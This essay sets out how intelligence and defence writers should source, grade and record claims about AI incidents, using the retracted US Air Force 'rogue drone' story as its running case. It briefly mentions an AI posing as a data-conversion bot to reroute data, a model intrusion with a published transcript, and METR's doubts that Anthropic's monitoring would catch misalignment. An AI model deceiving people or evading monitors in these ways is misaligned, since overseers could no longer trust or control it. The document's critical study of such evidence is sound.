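American intelligence analysts work under some of the strictest written rules, ODNI's nine "tradecraft standards". Several require more than describing sources honestly. Analysts should identify plausible alternative explanations, state any assumption a judgement depends on, and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on the evidence and their grasp of the subject. ODNI doesn't allow them to state both in the same sentence.

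An analyst who read the drone story on 1 June 2023 might have written that the test had probably taken place and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this was low because the only source was one summary of one talk. The first sentence would have been wrong, but readers would have known from the second how little evidence supported it.

The rule about alternatives would have helped more. The Air Force might have run the test, Hamilton might have described an exercise on paper, or the magazine's editors might have misunderstood the talk. A real test would have left a record, so an analyst who wrote out all three explanations would have known to ask for it.

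In its sourcing directive, ODNI tells analysts to cite "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. Under that rule, an analyst could not have cited a newspaper for the drone story when the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary was available online, but could have cited the summary itself. If a source is a web page that may change, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year, so a reviewer can see what the analyst saw. But a copy of the summary saved on 31 May would have preserved the mistake, and the directive contains no instruction to check the live page again.

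The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment probably lacks references because of another clause, under which agencies remove the sourcing from products intended for public release. The missing references therefore don't show that the section was carelessly sourced, but public readers couldn't tell if it had been.

ODNI has since added a standard for citing public and commercial information, the kind of material that incident stories come from. The standard, signed in December 2024, covers the output of AI services, according to Federal News Network.

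Britain's equivalent rules come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). PHIA (2025) expects analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement and on contradictory information that affects it. Under this standard, any file on the drone story from 2 June 2023 onwards would have had to include the denial. PHIA also expects judgements that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe, so "AI drones may turn on their operators" would not qualify.

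PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of wording to avoid, because it hints at a judgement without making one. Hamilton's corrected claim, that the outcome was plausible, comes close to this wording. British and American probability terms also differ slightly. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent on the American scale and roughly 55 to 75 per cent on the British one, so an analyst who borrows an ally's judgement should check which scale it uses.

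An assessment can follow the rules and still be wrong. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three tests that agencies have used: whether the analysis met tradecraft standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds none of them perfect. A paragraph on the drone story could have met tradecraft standards on 1 June and been found inaccurate by the next morning.

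The standards also have a gap in coverage. ODNI and PHIA wrote them for intelligence analysts, but the garbled AI claims that reached official readers were in a concept note, a foresight report and a briefing for Congress.

### Grading the source

Defence and security organisations have used a grading system called the Admiralty Code since the 1940s. Graders give each piece of information a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for its credibility, and they are supposed to decide the two separately. A 1 means other sources confirm the information, and a 6 means nobody can judge whether it is true.

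Hamilton would have earned an A or a B as a source. His story arguably deserved a 6, because it had no second source and no test record. "B6" sums up the position on 1 June well, because a trustworthy person had made a claim that nobody could check.

Unfortunately, people seem to pay more attention to the letter. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate information with different combinations of the two grades. Ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the source's reliability than on the information's credibility. Participants were also less consistent with themselves when one grade was high and the other low, as in B6, than when the grades roughly agreed. They were less consistent when both grades were at the same extreme, too. More encouragingly,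 the perceived accuracy of a piece of information, rather than its perceived trustworthiness, predicted whether they would use it.

Five students at the US Army War College used a simpler method in *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence Generated Content* (Jackson, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). They put L, M or H after each citation, for low, moderate or high source reliability. They were answering a question from the Army's deputy chief of staff for intelligence about how adversaries might use AI-generated content for deception up to 2033. They reported that they were not subject experts, had little time and held only moderate confidence in the overall estimate. Still, grading every reference gives readers more help than *Global Strategic Trends* does.

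But readers can't learn much from a one-letter grade. A story from a colonel in charge of AI testing, reported by a respected professional society, would surely have rated an H. Readers also can't tell from a grade what kind of event a story describes. The students describe a vulnerability, found by the company Lasso Security, in which an AI "claimed to be a data conversion bot", rerouted data and altered a repository. They then write that the findings showed such an attack "is possible". Readers could not tell from an L or an H whether an AI did this unprompted, researchers staged it, or researchers only worked out that somebody could do it.

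The students' probabilities have a similar problem. The students adopted ODNI's terms, in which "very likely" covers 80 to 95 per cent, but narrowed the ranges. They put the chance that AI-assisted phishing would cause more than $90 billion in losses by 2028 at 88 to 92 per cent, and the chance that China would augment its cyber operations with AI-generated content by 2029 at 82 to 85 per cent. It is hard to imagine what evidence could support either range. PHIA prefers words to numbers partly to avoid implying such precision.

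Asking for the test record works better than any of these grades. A real simulation leaves a date, the name of the simulator, the rule for awarding points, and a log of the runs. Nobody could have produced these for Hamilton's drone, on 1 June or since. For the Mythos 5 intrusion, Anthropic could produce a transcript. Asking for the record also doesn't require judging whether the story sounds plausible, which is where people's instincts about killer robots mislead them most.

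This check has limits because the record of a classified test may exist but be unavailable. An outsider who gets no answer has therefore learned little. A defence analyst is better placed than a reporter, because the analyst can ask the test wing through official channels and may have the clearance to see the reply.

### Incident collections

Officials who lack the time to chase records can consult the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures. Sean McGregor started it on the model of the aviation industry's shared accident records, which have helped make flying much safer. But while specialist teams investigate each aviation accident, the database relies on members of the public to submit news and trade reports through a web form, and on editors to review them.

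*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. The database's editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, and they advise contributors to record a harm if there is a "plausible argument" that one occurred. An entry therefore proves only that somebody made an allegation, though the threshold is sensible for a catalogue meant to catch problems early.

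The editors also tag official responses from the system's developers or users. Only 48 incidents, or 5 per cent, had one. A response must directly acknowledge the incident to qualify, so a denial that any incident took place, like the Air Force's, fits the category badly.

Critics complain that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from. Richards and colleagues accept this and argue that the database is more useful for studying who is and isn't held accountable for a failure. They mention one exception, the first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, from which a 2022 study identified 24 sources of risk. Official investigators had published their findings on that crash, but no such findings exist for most entries in the database.

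The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated collection. Its AI Incidents Monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to OECD's *AI Incidents*. Software summarises the news articles about an event, labels the event an incident or a hazard (something that has done no harm but plausibly could), and adds a paragraph of reasoning. Entries carry a notice that they should not be reported as the OECD's official views.

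The military entries show how broad "plausibly could" is. In OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone and Rafale Jet Demonstrate Collaborative Electronic Warfare Strike*, a drone locates an enemy radar and passes its position to a fighter for a simulated strike. Everything worked and nobody was hurt. The software still labelled the demonstration a hazard because such systems could cause injury in a real conflict, reasoning that would make nearly every successful weapons test a hazard.

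OECD's *Shield AI Demonstrates Autonomous Drone Swarm for Military Use* (2023) covers another successful demonstration, of surveillance drones. According to its summary, "no harm has yet occurred". OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) covers a drone that fired a real missile at a digital target under human supervision. A minister who heard that the monitor held many entries on military AI would probably not expect them to include tests that had gone to plan.

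The software can also combine separate events in one entry. OECD's *AI-Controlled Military Systems Cause Real-World Harm and Raise Ethical Concerns* (2024) combines articles about AI-flown jets in practice dogfights, F-16 crashes, and drone strikes in a war. The whole entry counts as an incident because of the strikes, although according to its reasoning the crashes do not confirm any harm by AI. Anyone who cites the entry for the dogfights will therefore cite a page with "Real-World Harm" in its title.

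| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who sorts the material | Editors, from public submissions | Software, from news articles |
| Hypotheticals | Outside the definition, unless a report alleges a real event | A simulated strike can count as a hazard |
| Corrections | Editors tag official responses, but few exist | The Rafale entry has no field for them |
| Duplicates | Editors file reports of one event together | Software groups articles, sometimes about different events |

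A strict editor at the AI Incident Database would have rejected the drone story even if it had been true, because the operator was simulated and no real person was harmed. The OECD's software would probably have classified it as a hazard, whether or not the test took place.

Duplicates matter because many reports of one story can look like corroboration. SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023) found that several media outlets in south-eastern Europe, including Serbia's public broadcaster, had repeated the story, and that many had left out Hamilton's clarification. Suppose one independent witness would multiply the odds that the test happened by 5. A second would multiply them by 5 again, for a total factor of 25. Twenty articles based on the same summary still multiply the odds by only 5, and once Hamilton withdraws the claim, they no longer raise the odds at all.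 Incidents in the AI Incident Database have between one and 58 reports each, and those counts mostly reflect press interest.

### News coverage as evidence

Some researchers want risk assessors to use the news more, because journalists are independent of AI companies and notice harms that engineers overlook. In two 2025 studies, one team tried to measure what the news contains.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 20,935 articles that described some effect of AI, summarise the negative effects, and sort them using a list of risks compiled at MIT. Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most, though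 much less in Israeli and Indian outlets than elsewhere. Among American outlets, those on the right gave most attention to malicious use of AI, and those on the left to socioeconomic and environmental risks.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 47,731 descriptions of negative effects in 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and, lastly, environmental risks.

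So environmental risks are part of the top category in one study and rank last in the other. The main reason is presumably that the MIT list groups them with socioeconomic risks, while the team's own categories in the larger study separate the two. An official who quoted either ranking without explaining its categories could misrepresent what journalists worry about.

Both samples also come from the same news index over the same months. The team could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles selected for one study and 26.2 per cent for the other, largely because of paywalls, so both samples lean towards free news. The six-country study is also partly circular, because nine of its 40 search terms came from articles already in the AI Incident Database.

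Neither study was designed to check whether the reported events happened. The rogue drone story appeared in June 2023, in the middle of the period, and an article about it could have added to the count just as an article about a real crash would. Allaham and colleagues present coverage as a guide to what the public hears and which risks it considers important, which is reasonable. A defence assessor could use coverage to predict which stories a minister will already have heard, and prepare corrections.

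### Expert channels

Specialists can do some of the checking for officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gathers research on general-purpose AI for governments. According to Xavier's (2026) summary in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the report found that several kinds of harm are already happening, including scams, fraud and blackmail, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. An official writing about a single incident can use the report to check whether anyone knows how often such incidents happen. But a report that takes months to prepare can't help with a new story. The Air Force denied the drone story within a day of the first big articles, before any such report could have covered it.

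Government institutes can be quicker, and they sometimes hold the first record, as the UK AI Security Institute did for one of the Mythos 5 incidents. A Ministry of Defence writer could ask the institute's staff what happened in a test they ran. If another organisation ran the test, the institute would need access to that organisation's records.

Outside evaluators are the remaining option, and a review that METR published on 20 October 2026 is a good example of such a check. Anthropic had stated that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR also called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's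 methods would detect a higher risk.

METR thus kept the likelihood of harm separate from confidence in the evidence, as ODNI asks its analysts to do. It also explained why it agreed, so readers can tell when the agreement might no longer hold. If the risk is low because the models can't do much damage, a more capable model needs a new assessment. An official who wrote only that "independent evaluators agree the risk is low" would be quoting METR accurately but omitting the reason for its agreement, which matters most for planning.

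Readers still can't check some of the examples METR saw, because the public version leaves them out. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the details companies withhold are not always reassuring ones or trade secrets. The public has METR's conclusion without the cases behind it, much as it has the American threat assessment without the endnotes. A ministry with the right agreements could ask to see the examples. Everyone else has to decide how far to trust METR as a source, though they can also weigh its published argument.

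### How much evidence to wait for

Strict checks take time, and some researchers worry that governments will use the lack of proof as an excuse to do nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". As Xavier explains it, acting too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell oppose waiting for strong evidence before regulating AI. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that governments start with rules that produce information, such as requirements for incident reports and independent risk assessments,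 and protections for whistleblowers, so that better evidence exists when they decide on anything more drastic.

The opposing camp worries that rules based on speculation will be costly, miss the real dangers and prove hard to remove. The tobacco comparison is somewhat selective, because the feared harm in that case turned out to be real. Many alarms about technology have proved false, and a government that had acted on all of them would have achieved little. However, the two camps are fairly close in practice. Hardly anyone seems to oppose incident reporting on the ground that too few incidents have been reported, and Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who favour evidence-based policy, argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should also help to generate evidence.

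For a defence ministry, how long to wait should depend on what it proposes to do. If a precaution works, it is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of the failure without the precaution, L is the loss that the failure would cause, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that checking whether a test network is really cut off from the internet costs £10,000 and could prevent a £5 million loss. The check is worth making if the chance of failure is above 0.2 per cent, and one documented intrusion is ample reason to think it might be. Suppose instead that cancelling an aircraft costs £500 million and would prevent a £1 billion loss. Then the chance has to exceed 50 per cent, and no single incident could establish that.

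Casper and colleagues' argument is about acting when p is low, and it does not support using a false story to estimate p. A ministry can act on weak evidence and still describe that evidence correctly.

### A provenance record

A writer could record most of these checks on a short form for each incident and keep it with the draft. In Britain, the form would naturally go in the fully referenced audit copy. The entries below are for the drone story, and the Air Force's wording comes from a statement that Air Force Times quoted.

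| Question | Entry for the drone story |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | In a US Air Force simulation, an AI drone killed its operator |
| What is the first record? | The Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of Hamilton's talk, published 26 May 2023 |
| Was it real use, a live test, a simulation or a hypothetical? | A hypothetical |
| Who set up the conditions? | Unknown; Hamilton attributed the idea to people outside the military |
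| Is there a log, paper or transcript of the event? | No |
| Does anyone confirm it independently? | No; the reports all go back to the talk |
| What do those involved say now? | Hamilton: he "mis-spoke". Air Force: "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" |
| What can it support? | A badly chosen reward can make it pay to remove the operator |
| What can it not support? | That any drone has done this, or how often one would |

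A writer checking the story on 1 June 2023, before the retraction, would have wrongly answered "a simulation" to the third question. The writer would still have found no log and no independent confirmation, and that should have been enough to keep the story out of an assessment.

For the Mythos 5 intrusion, the same two questions lead to a published transcript and to the real systems that installed the package. What matters most in this case is what those involved say now. The writer should check this again on the day the document goes to print, because an answer copied from Anthropic's July account would have been out of date by September.

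A writer who still wanted to use the drone story after filling in the form could describe it as a hypothetical that a US Air Force colonel once presented as an actual test.
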